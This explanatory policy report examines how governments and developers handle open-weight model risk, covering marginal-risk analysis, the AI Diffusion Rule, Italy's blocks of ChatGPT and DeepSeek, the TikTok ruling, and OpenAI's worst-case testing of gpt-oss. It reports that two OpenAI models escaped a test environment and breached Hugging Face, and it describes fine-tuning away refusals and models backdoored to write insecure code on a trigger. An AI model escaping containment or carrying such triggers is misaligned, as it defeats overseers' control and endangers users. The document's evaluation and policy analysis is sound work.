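3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against distributing abusive images.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little. An analyst can also compare open release with hosted access to the same model, but must then check how well the hosted safeguards work.
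5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve and how cheap they will be to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk. The biosecurity study identified a threat and gave some attention to existing defences, but it left out the other four steps. They wrote that an incomplete study could not by itself show that open models had made society less safe, though it was not necessarily wrong. They also cited two experiments from 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with using the internet.

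They then analyzed two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low because they knew of no case in which attackers had used open models successfully, attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Hosted access would not necessarily be much safer, because a provider may be unable to tell an attacker's search from a defender's.

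For sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used earlier techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, after which anyone could use the modified model without much skill, and there were already several documented cases of harm. They thought it was generally not feasible to stop these models from spreading, because some run on a phone or laptop, and recommended targeting both the distribution of the images and the models tailored for this abuse.

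A ban on new models could therefore do little to stop the misuse with the clearest marginal risk. The narrower measures were more practical, though they might also fail because people can share images anonymously or over encrypted channels.

Later work has filled only part of the gap in the evidence. Before releasing its gpt-oss model in August 2025, OpenAI tested it against other open and closed models, the kind of comparison that step 4 requires. But Tse and colleagues found in 2026 that most evaluations still did not compare a model with other models, and noted that a comparison at release cannot show what harm a model will do later.

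The low rating for hacking also dates from early 2024. In late July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish their weights (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*). The incident does not show how much an open-weight model would add to the risk of hacking. But if closed models are good indicators of what open ones will later do, as NTIA thought, the 2024 rating is no longer reliable. The rating also depended on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers.

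### Objections to marginal risk

Small increases in risk can compound into a large one, which the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" scenario. The report recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable limit on the risk they will tolerate, then compare marginal risk against it. In the earlier invented example, where each release raised the risk by 5%, a limit 30% above the starting level would allow five releases but not a sixth, even though the sixth would add only slightly more risk than the fifth.

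A fixed limit on total risk resolves the objection in principle, but it requires estimating that total as well as each addition, which is harder. Developers who publish first also use up the allowed risk, leaving less for those who publish later. No such limit exists yet for open weights, and Tse and colleagues noted that nobody had set out risk thresholds specific to them.

A related objection is that the baseline changes with every release, so a developer can lower its own model's measured risk by waiting for a rival to release one first. NTIA compared new models with those already in circulation because published weights are hard to withdraw.

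This comparison is the right way to estimate what a ban would achieve, but it doesn't show that the current level of risk is acceptable. NTIA itself wrote that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. A regulator could partly address this objection by publishing two estimates of each model's added risk, one relative to what is available now and one relative to what was available on a fixed date.

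Including other open models in the baseline can also make every new one look harmless. Suppose two American developers are about to publish equally dangerous models. Each can argue that its release adds no risk because people could use the other's model. A regulator who judges them separately might approve both, although together they add substantial risk.

The regulator can avoid this by leaving out of the baseline any model that the proposed measure would also stop. If an order applies to only one company's model, the other company's model stays in the baseline, but a rule that covers both excludes both. Foreign models usually have to stay in, since American law can do little to prevent their publication. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows this choice because it accepts hypothetical baselines as well as the present situation. The drawback is that analysts can choose the baseline that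 gives the answer they prefer.

The most basic objection is that a lack of studies doesn't show that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues rated hacking risk as low partly because they knew of no successful attacks with open models. But they also pointed out that developers cannot see how people use a model on their own computers. Such attacks could therefore easily go unrecorded. Similarly, if the seven studies they reviewed didn't measure the added risk, those studies didn't show that it was small. Kapoor and colleagues accepted much of this. They said their framework did not account for dangers nobody had thought of, and that it was not a complete method for deciding on a release because it did not weigh risks against benefits.

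Defenders of open release can reply that missing evidence doesn't justify a ban either, since there are always more studies to do on a new technology. This argument works well against a permanent ban but less well against a short delay to do a particular study.

NTIA recognised that if it waited, evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after a model's release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. It hoped to get earlier warning from closed models. Requiring a period of testing before publication would have addressed the problem more directly. NTIA discussed compulsory staged release as an option but did not recommend it at that time.

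### The AI Diffusion Rule

Six months later the Commerce Department did restrict weights, but only those that developers kept private. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS also expected such models to support cyberattacks, foreign militaries and mass surveillance.

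The rule controlled exports of AI chips and the weights of the most capable closed models, defined as those that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced ones soon would. An exporter needed a licence to send these weights to any country. Companies based in the United States or any of 18 partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could use an exception if they stored the weights securely. Officials would normally refuse licences for recipients based elsewhere.

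The rule exempted published weights, however capable the model. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule did not inhibit their publication "in any way". A developer might therefore need a licence to send weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them online, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download them. The encryption rules of the 1990s had a similar gap because they exempted printed code.

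The government's reasons are clearest in a leaked draft from December 2024, quoted in Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* (2025). Officials wrote in it that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of publishing without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". This judgement applied to the models of the time and could change as open models improved. Transformer added that the government could not control the distribution of open weights even if it wanted to. That is largely true of weights already online, but the government could still try to stop an American developer from publishing new ones, subject to the First Amendment.

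The rule's text also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS (2025) explained in a note that the control did not apply to a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one as capable as the most advanced published model. It would judge capability by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and developers could ask for confirmation that their model was exempt. Leaving aside the rule's other exemptions, the controls started at whichever was higher:

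*T* = max(10²⁶, *C*)

Here *C* is the number of operations needed to match the best published model. If *C* rose to 3 × 10²⁶, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations without a licence, but would still need a licence for one trained with 4 × 10²⁶.

The rule turned a form of marginal risk into a legal threshold. Restricting a closed model protects little if an adversary can download an equally capable open one, so the rule would have lifted the restriction automatically in that case. But it did nothing to stop anyone from publishing that open model. This wrote into law the moving baseline that critics worried about, because each more capable open release could remove controls from a group of closed models.

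The threshold was also a rough measure of risk. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that BIS treated computing operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. BIS also used general benchmarks to compare models. Kapoor and colleagues had shown that marginal risk can differ greatly between kinds of misuse. Under the rule, an open model that excelled at general tasks could have ended the controls on a closed model with unusual skill in virology.

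*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. The argument is strong for amateurs. Someone without a laboratory's resources would be far more likely to download an open model, which the rule allowed, than to obtain closed weights from abroad. The argument is weaker for states such as China, which could gain from closed weights as long as these were more capable than anything they could download or build. How much the rule could protect against such states depended on the size of that gap.

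The rule never provided this protection in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it. GAO, the congressional watchdog, later noted that the department had only begun rescinding the rule, so it remained on the books. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress.

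BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in a new rule on remote access to computing power. The new rule's text, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), confirms that the old one "has never been enforced". The government had still not restricted the publication of weights, though it had begun to reconsider how to treat open models. Mitchell reported that officials told AI companies in August 2026 that the government might extend its voluntary reviews of advanced models to open-weight ones, which were then exempt.

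## Blocking a service over personal data: ChatGPT in Italy, DeepSeek and TikTok

While the US government did not restrict published weights, authorities in other countries restricted hosted services, more out of concern for personal data than over misuse of the models. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and all of it goes to the provider's servers. The provider might use it unlawfully, lose it to hackers or hand it to a foreign state. Blocking the service stops the data from reaching the provider. Rules on what the provider may do with the data can also protect people, if someone can enforce them.

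### Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI's ChatGPT suffered a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, Garante Privacy (the Garante), ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while it investigated. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

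The Garante said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting masses of personal data to train its models, that some of ChatGPT's answers about people were false, and that nothing checked users' ages although the service was meant for people over 13. It restated the last two complaints in a later decision in the same case, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, and OpenAI itself withdrew the service from Italy, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported.

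The Garante and OpenAI met by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The Garante would suspend the block once OpenAI had met seven of them, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show it to users before they signed up. It had to give everyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to the use of their data. It also had to let them have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased.

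OpenAI had to change its legal basis for training on users' chats from its contract with them to either their consent or "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. It also had to ask users their age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18. The remaining two conditions had later deadlines, with OpenAI required to run a publicity campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and start introducing proper age verification by 30 September.

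ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI had added a form that let any European user keep their chats out of training (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis (Chiara, 2025).

The narrower conditions that replaced the broad ban protected people at least as well against much of the harm the Garante had named. The ban kept most Italians' new chats off OpenAI's servers for four weeks, but it did nothing about data the company had already used in training, and someone in Paris could still get a false answer about a person in Milan. The conditions addressed both problems, at least in principle, through the rights to object and to demand corrections.

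The main gap in the narrower measures was the protection of children. Blocking a service keeps out nearly all of them, but an age gate that accepts whatever age a user types in only stops children who give their real age.

How fully OpenAI met the conditions remains unsettled. In November 2024 the Garante fined it €15 million, partly for lacking age verification and for not running the publicity campaign as ordered. Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the fine in March 2026. It held that the Garante should have passed the case to the Irish data-protection authority, which became the lead authority for OpenAI in February 2024 after recognising the company's new Irish subsidiary as its EU base. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out. The legal scholars Theodore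 Christakis and Giulio Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), find the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and say it opens a gap in enforcement.

The Garante might not have got the same changes without a block. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI changed its product because a regulator forced it to, and would not have done so voluntarily. Spain, France and Poland opened investigations without blocking ChatGPT, and three years later none had published a final decision about its launch. Their residents still got the opt-out form, so Italy's block gave them some protection too.

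But regulators have also won concessions without closing a service. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The pause lasted nearly a year, and Meta resumed with clearer notices and an easier way to object. The pause was narrower than Italy's measure because it stopped the disputed use of the data and left both services running. It may have been easier to arrange because Meta already answered to the Irish authority, whereas OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU in 2023.

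### What the block cost and how people got round it

The Italian block began suddenly and applied in only one country, so economists could use it as a natural experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) covers more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who use GitHub. It measures how Italian output changed between the Monday and Tuesday before the block and the Monday and Tuesday after it, then subtracts the change in Austria and France over the same days. The difference is the effect of the block if output in the three countries would otherwise have moved together.

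They reported that Italian programmers' output, measured by releases (finished versions of software published for others to download), fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day 2.4% of this group published a release, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points.

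About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so the fall was only from roughly 23 people a day to 12. The standard error is large enough that the true fall could plausibly have been anywhere from 10% to 90%. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in the same users' total activity or in how much code they contributed, and no significant effect on releases over the next three working days.

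The economists later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the block. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, so the earlier 50% figure is a poor guide to the block's effect on productivity. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. Experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer reported problems.

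A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found moderate losses. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. The longer period is better for judging the effects of a lasting block, since software projects take weeks, but it also leaves more time for something unrelated to affect one country and not the others.

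Many Italians looked for a way round the block. The usual method is a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, and over the week they averaged 21 points above the expected level. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that anyone used one, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted users of Tor, a free network that hides where a connection comes from. The number of people using Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed, but the number using its unlisted ones, which are harder for websites to detect, rose by just under 10%.

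These studies measured the losses the block caused and how people evaded it, but not how well it protected personal data. That would require knowing how much personal data the block kept from OpenAI and what harm that data would have caused. The evasion figures suggest that people got around the block, but they can't show to what extent, because the researchers had no daily figures on VPN use. Many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, so a block may protect office data better than private chats. People who switched to another chatbot gave their data to a different company, which may have handled it no better.

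The main benefit of the block was probably the conditions OpenAI accepted. Measures of programmers' output don't capture that benefit, so someone who reads only the economics could wrongly conclude that the block did nothing but harm.

### DeepSeek: a block, a pause and bans on government devices

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a model that rivalled ChatGPT at much lower cost. According to its privacy policy, the company stored users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China. This added the risk that a foreign government could demand the data, a concern Italy had not raised about OpenAI.

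When the Garante questioned DeepSeek, the company responded very differently from OpenAI. It said that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that the app was gone but the website was still reachable from Italy (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). It ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* describes this as a definitive limit, whereas the ChatGPT order had been provisional.

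The order forbidding DeepSeek to process Italians' data was still in force in March 2026. But in December 2025 AGCM, Italy's competition authority, noted that people in Italy could use DeepSeek's web chat and that the company had withdrawn the app voluntarily. Cross-Border Data Forum therefore overstated the situation when it described DeepSeek in March 2026 as effectively excluded from Italy. AGCM was investigating whether DeepSeek warned users that its answers might be false. It closed the case when the company promised, among other things, a permanent warning in Italian under the box where users type, according to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

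Italy's block on DeepSeek probably kept some data out of China, because fewer people use a service that is missing from the app stores, though nobody has published a figure. Conditions like those the Garante set for OpenAI might have protected people better, but DeepSeek had no office in the EU and denied that EU law applied to it, so the Garante had little reason to trust its promises.

South Korea's regulator found DeepSeek more cooperative. According to a Reuters list of countries' actions in Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), the company admitted in February 2025 that it had not taken some of the country's data-protection rules into account. The regulator had new downloads of the app suspended, and the service became available again at the end of April. The list, from January 2026, includes no later restriction in South Korea.

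A pause on downloads is narrower than a block because people who already have the app can keep using it. It also protects them less, since their data still goes to China. The pause is meant to pressure the company by stopping its growth. This can work on a company that wants to stay in the market, as it did with OpenAI in Italy, but a company prepared to leave has much less reason to comply.

Most governments that acted against DeepSeek restricted only their own staff. In February 2025, Australia banned it from government devices and Taiwan banned it from government departments. The Czech Republic banned it from its whole public administration in July. The Netherlands banned civil servants from using the app, and its privacy watchdog announced an investigation into DeepSeek's data collection and urged the public to be careful. Germany went further and asked Apple and Google to remove the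 app from their stores. Reuters still listed the bans on official use in January 2026, and in July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products.

Banning a service on government devices is a narrower measure, aimed at protecting the data a foreign intelligence service would probably want most. It causes little disruption, because officials can use other chatbots and the public keeps its access. It is also easy to enforce, since the government controls the devices. But it doesn't cover what officials type into their own phones, or any data about people outside government.

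The bans may also have prevented very little use of DeepSeek. By June 2025 the US Department of Agriculture had recorded one attempt to reach it from the department's systems since January, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*. That suggests a small risk on the department's own network, though staff who know a site is blocked may not bother to try it. Some Pentagon staff had used DeepSeek before their department blocked it.

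Secrets can also leak to domestic providers. FedScoop's *Homeland Security cuts off access to ChatGPT and other commercial AI* reports that in May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security stopped its staff from using commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Claude and directed them to DHSChat, a system built in a secure environment. India's finance ministry also asked employees to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work. Both were trying to keep confidential material off outside servers in any country.

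### TikTok and the alternatives the Supreme Court set aside

The leading American case on foreign access to personal data concerns TikTok, a video app rather than an AI model. Congress made it illegal for companies in the United States to distribute, maintain or update TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of the American business. The government feared that China would obtain the data of the app's more than 170 million American users and secretly influence which videos they saw.

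TikTok and a group of its users argued that narrower measures would be enough:

- Disclosure rules would have told people where their data might go. They would not have stopped it from going there.
- Limits on data sharing would have forbidden transfers to China, which protects people only if the government can detect a breach.
- A wider device ban would have built on the existing ban on government phones. It would have protected more officials, but most of the 170 million users were not officials.
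- A security agreement would have put TikTok's American data under outside supervision. TikTok negotiated over one with the government in 2021 and 2022, until officials decided that its proposal would not reduce the risk enough.

TikTok's proposed security agreement was the most serious alternative to the ban. If it had worked, it would have kept the data from China while leaving the app available. But it depended on supervisors noticing if engineers who answered to ByteDance copied data, and the government did not believe they would.

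According to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the TikTok law under a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny. The court accepted the concerns about both data and manipulated content. In January 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court also upheld the law, but on a narrower ground. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because collecting data has nothing to do with what anyone says on the app.

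Under that test, the justices did not have to decide whether the alternatives would protect data equally well. They gave the government "latitude" to choose among solutions, and SCOTUSblog reports that they did not think the law's validity depended on whether judges considered it the best solution. A Federalist Society case summary gives two further reasons for the result: Congress had substantial evidence of how much data TikTok collects and of China's power to make companies hand data over, and the law let the app continue if ByteDance sold it. The ban was therefore conditional, much like Italy's block of ChatGPT.

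The Court also accepted as reasonable the government's inference that China might spy through the TikTok app, even if it had not done so yet. TikTok had argued that this was unlikely because China had better methods. Judges are usually reluctant to reject such predictions about foreign governments, partly because they have no good way to test them.

The narrower measures might also have failed under a stricter test. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in a separate opinion, doubted that intermediate scrutiny was the right test. He still thought the law would survive a stricter one, partly because the government had spent years exploring alternatives with TikTok before rejecting them.

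The Court did not decide whether the First Amendment applies to such a law, although Justice Sotomayor thought it plainly did. The Court also did not say whether the fear of manipulated content could have justified the law by itself. This matters for AI because critics of Chinese models often object to the models' answers as well as to where the data goes, and a ban based on those answers would look much more like a restriction on speech.

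The ruling also depended on facts about TikTok. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (2025) quotes the Court as pointing to the app's "scale and susceptibility to foreign adversary control", together with its sensitive data. A judge would have to weigh these facts again for a foreign chatbot, which might have far fewer American users but receive more revealing material, such as company documents.

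The TikTok ban provided almost no evidence about whether blocking a service protects personal data. TikTok went dark after the ruling and returned before many users noticed, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

### Running the model on one's own machine

A language model works on its own once somebody has the weights, and DeepSeek publishes its weights. A hospital can therefore download a DeepSeek model, run it on its own computers and type in patient records without sending anything to China. Most people don't have a machine large enough for the best models, but they can use a copy hosted by a company in their own country. Their data then goes to that company, which local regulators can inspect. TikTok's users could not protect their data by copying the app onto their own servers, because the app is worth little without everyone else's videos.

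Open weights can make a narrower measure possible for this kind of risk. A government could block DeepSeek's app and website without restricting the weights. If the only worry is that prompts reach China, this would protect people as well as banning the model altogether, and they would keep nearly all of its usefulness.

Substitution weakens a ban meant to prevent misuse, but it helps a block on a hosted service meant to stop data from flowing to one company. People who switch to a local copy of the same model no longer send that company their data, so the block is more effective when more people switch.

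Leaving a model's weights available protects personal data only if people switch from the app to a local copy. The app is free and takes seconds to install, while running a model takes equipment and some skill. If a government does nothing more, most users will probably stay with the app. A business or public agency can require its staff to use a local copy, so this measure suits organisations better than private individuals.

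Running a model locally doesn't change what the model learned in training. Taiwan's government objected to censorship in DeepSeek's answers as well as to the data risk, and a downloaded copy can give the same censored answers. A developer could also train a model to behave differently in rare circumstances, for example by writing insecure code when a prompt mentions a particular organisation. Such behaviour is hard to find by testing. With internet access, such a model could also send data out, but disconnecting the machine would prevent that. The American order of July 2026 also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models, and MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* lists biased or harmful output among the reasons for it.

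Running an open-weight model locally can protect the person typing the prompt, but it does not help the people whose data was used in training, and it can make it harder to protect the people the model's answers are about. The Garante had required OpenAI to correct or erase false information about anyone in Italy who asked. OpenAI can do this on its own servers, for instance by blocking answers about a named person, and the change then reaches every user. DeepSeek could not do the same for copies people have already downloaded.

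## OpenAI's gpt-oss: measuring what a release adds before making it

Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to look for dangers before release. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its researchers trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how capable gpt-oss could become in the hands of a skilled attacker, and how much that would add to what attackers already had. Other developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of risk when users can remove the refusals.

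### Playing the attacker

The researchers, all from OpenAI, imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch, since anyone who could would have little need for gpt-oss. The researchers made a version of the model that no longer refused requests, then trained further versions for biology and for hacking. They did not release any of these versions.

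They compared the biology version with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with a version of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, that did not refuse requests either. The o3 results gave a rough upper limit on what an attacker could already get by tricking a hosted model.

OpenAI's safety policy defines a level of danger called "High". A model reaches it in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below this level, but in July 2025 it began treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

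| Biology test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss trained for misuse | Best of the three open models | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long answers about biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3) | 72.0 | 20 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek) | 39.2 | 54 |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek) | 32.2 | 36 |

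*Scores in per cent, from Wallace and colleagues. The released model scored zero on the second test because it refused to answer. The expert scores use a different definition in each test.*

The version trained for misuse scored about the same as o3 on the first two tests and well below it on the lab procedures. (On practical know-how, it is a point ahead of o3 in the paper's text but a point behind in the chart.) It clearly beat the other open models only on unpublished procedures. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests, on which the model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web search.

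The researchers tested hacking skill with competition puzzles in which players break into deliberately flawed systems. On professional-level puzzles, the version trained for hacking scored 3 points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The researchers also built five simulated computer networks that take several steps to break into, and no model completed any of them unaided. The extra training hardly helped, because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

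### The decision and the outside reviewers

OpenAI based its decision on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach High in biology or hacking. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that this was not possible. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close. Both answers favoured release, so OpenAI did not have to decide what to do if they conflicted, for example if a model reached High but an equally capable open model already existed.

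OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to check its method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in lab procedures, described the hypothetical attacker more precisely and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. It also created the test on unpublished procedures, whose answers no model could have seen online.

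The tests on lab procedures mattered most to the outcome. According to METR's (2025) account of the review, o3 had already beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except the one on published procedures. An early version of that test had overstated the models' ability, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. One recommendation was to stop using the test to decide whether a model is High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that dropping it would leave a major gap.

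METR remained unsatisfied on one urgent point because OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not whether they justified release.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

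*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* later appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Independent researchers can now train gpt-oss for misuse and see whether they get further than OpenAI did. This helps check the company's honesty, but it comes too late to stop the release. A government relying on pre-release tests instead of a ban would need to publish the threshold beforehand and have someone other than the developer apply it.

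### Does adding little justify release?

OpenAI's finding depends on which models it compared gpt-oss with. OpenAI started with DeepSeek's model and added the other two when they came out partway through the work. Averaged over the four tests in the table, the version of gpt-oss trained for misuse beat DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models by about 4 points each and Moonshot's by between 6 and 7. But its average lead over whichever of them did best on each test was about 2 points. Alibaba's model came out on 25 July, eleven days before gpt-oss, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, so the same gpt-oss would have appeared to add more if it had been released a few weeks earlier.

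OpenAI can reply that the comparison was biased against gpt-oss, because it underestimated what an attacker could do with the rival open models, which had neither web search nor training for misuse. Without web search or extra biology training, the version of gpt-oss that did not refuse requests beat those rivals only on the test of unpublished lab procedures. It trailed the best rival by 1 to 14 points on the other three tests. As far as these tests can measure, a ban on gpt-oss would therefore have kept very little biological ability from the public.

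OpenAI made no such comparison for hacking, where o3 was the only other model tested. It justified the release on that front by arguing that gpt-oss was too weak to carry out a serious attack, not that equally good open models were available. That may have been reason enough in August 2025, but it does not show how much the release added.

Benchmark scores are also an uncertain indicator of real harm. On the long questions about biological threats, o3 scored more than three times as high as the experts, yet OpenAI still judged it below High, so a high score on that test evidently does not mean a model can guide a beginner through making a weapon. Low scores are more informative, since a model that misses most errors in a lab procedure will probably give poor guidance on carrying one out. Trials that give beginners real laboratory tasks measure a model's help more directly.

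The scores do not reflect how easy a model is to run. The larger gpt-oss has 117 billion parameters, compared with 235 billion for Alibaba's model, and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss needs 16 gigabytes. An attacker with modest equipment might therefore gain something from gpt-oss even if a larger open model scores just as well. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only scores and that ease of use could matter too.

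A real attacker might also try harder than the simulated one. The researchers had fairly little training data, which included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model only basic tools. But they used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match. Letting the model answer repeatedly and choosing the most common answer did not improve its biology scores. METR points out that the study did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed. The study also did not consider that a biology company might retrain the model extensively for its own work and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

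Improvements after release are harder to rule out. The hacking version failed mainly at organising long tasks, and better software around the model might fix some of that. Wallace and colleagues estimated that this version would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Somebody could make that many attempts unnoticed while searching published code for flaws, but probably not while attacking a live network.

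New techniques usually work on other open models too, so the total risk from open models may rise while the marginal risk of gpt-oss stays small. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. A small marginal risk is not enough to justify publication, so OpenAI needed to ask its first question as well as its second.

Testing gpt-oss before releasing it probably protected the public from biological misuse nearly as well as a ban would have. It also kept the benefits of a free model that, according to OpenAI, came close to o3 on a test of health questions. For hacking, the difference in protection is unknown but was probably small, because every model did badly on the simulated networks.

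### How long a ban would protect

A national ban on publishing a model delays public access to its abilities until someone elsewhere publishes an equally capable one. The substitution share is fairly low until then and close to 1 afterwards. If the release would add *h* units of harm a month and an equally capable model appears after *L* months, the ban prevents roughly *h* × *L* units. With an invented *h* of 10, that is 40 units if the delay lasts four months and 70 if it lasts seven. The benefit can last longer if defenders use the delay to fix weaknesses that attackers would have exploited.

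For gpt-oss, *L* was about zero. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines the results of many tests, the larger gpt-oss model scores 141, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scores 142 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking scores 146. The margins of error overlap, but the scores show no sign that a ban would have delayed access to general ability.

A ban would have the most effect if it stopped the publication of a model as good as the best closed ones. In that case, *L* is roughly the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its general index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that since January the lag had been about four months.

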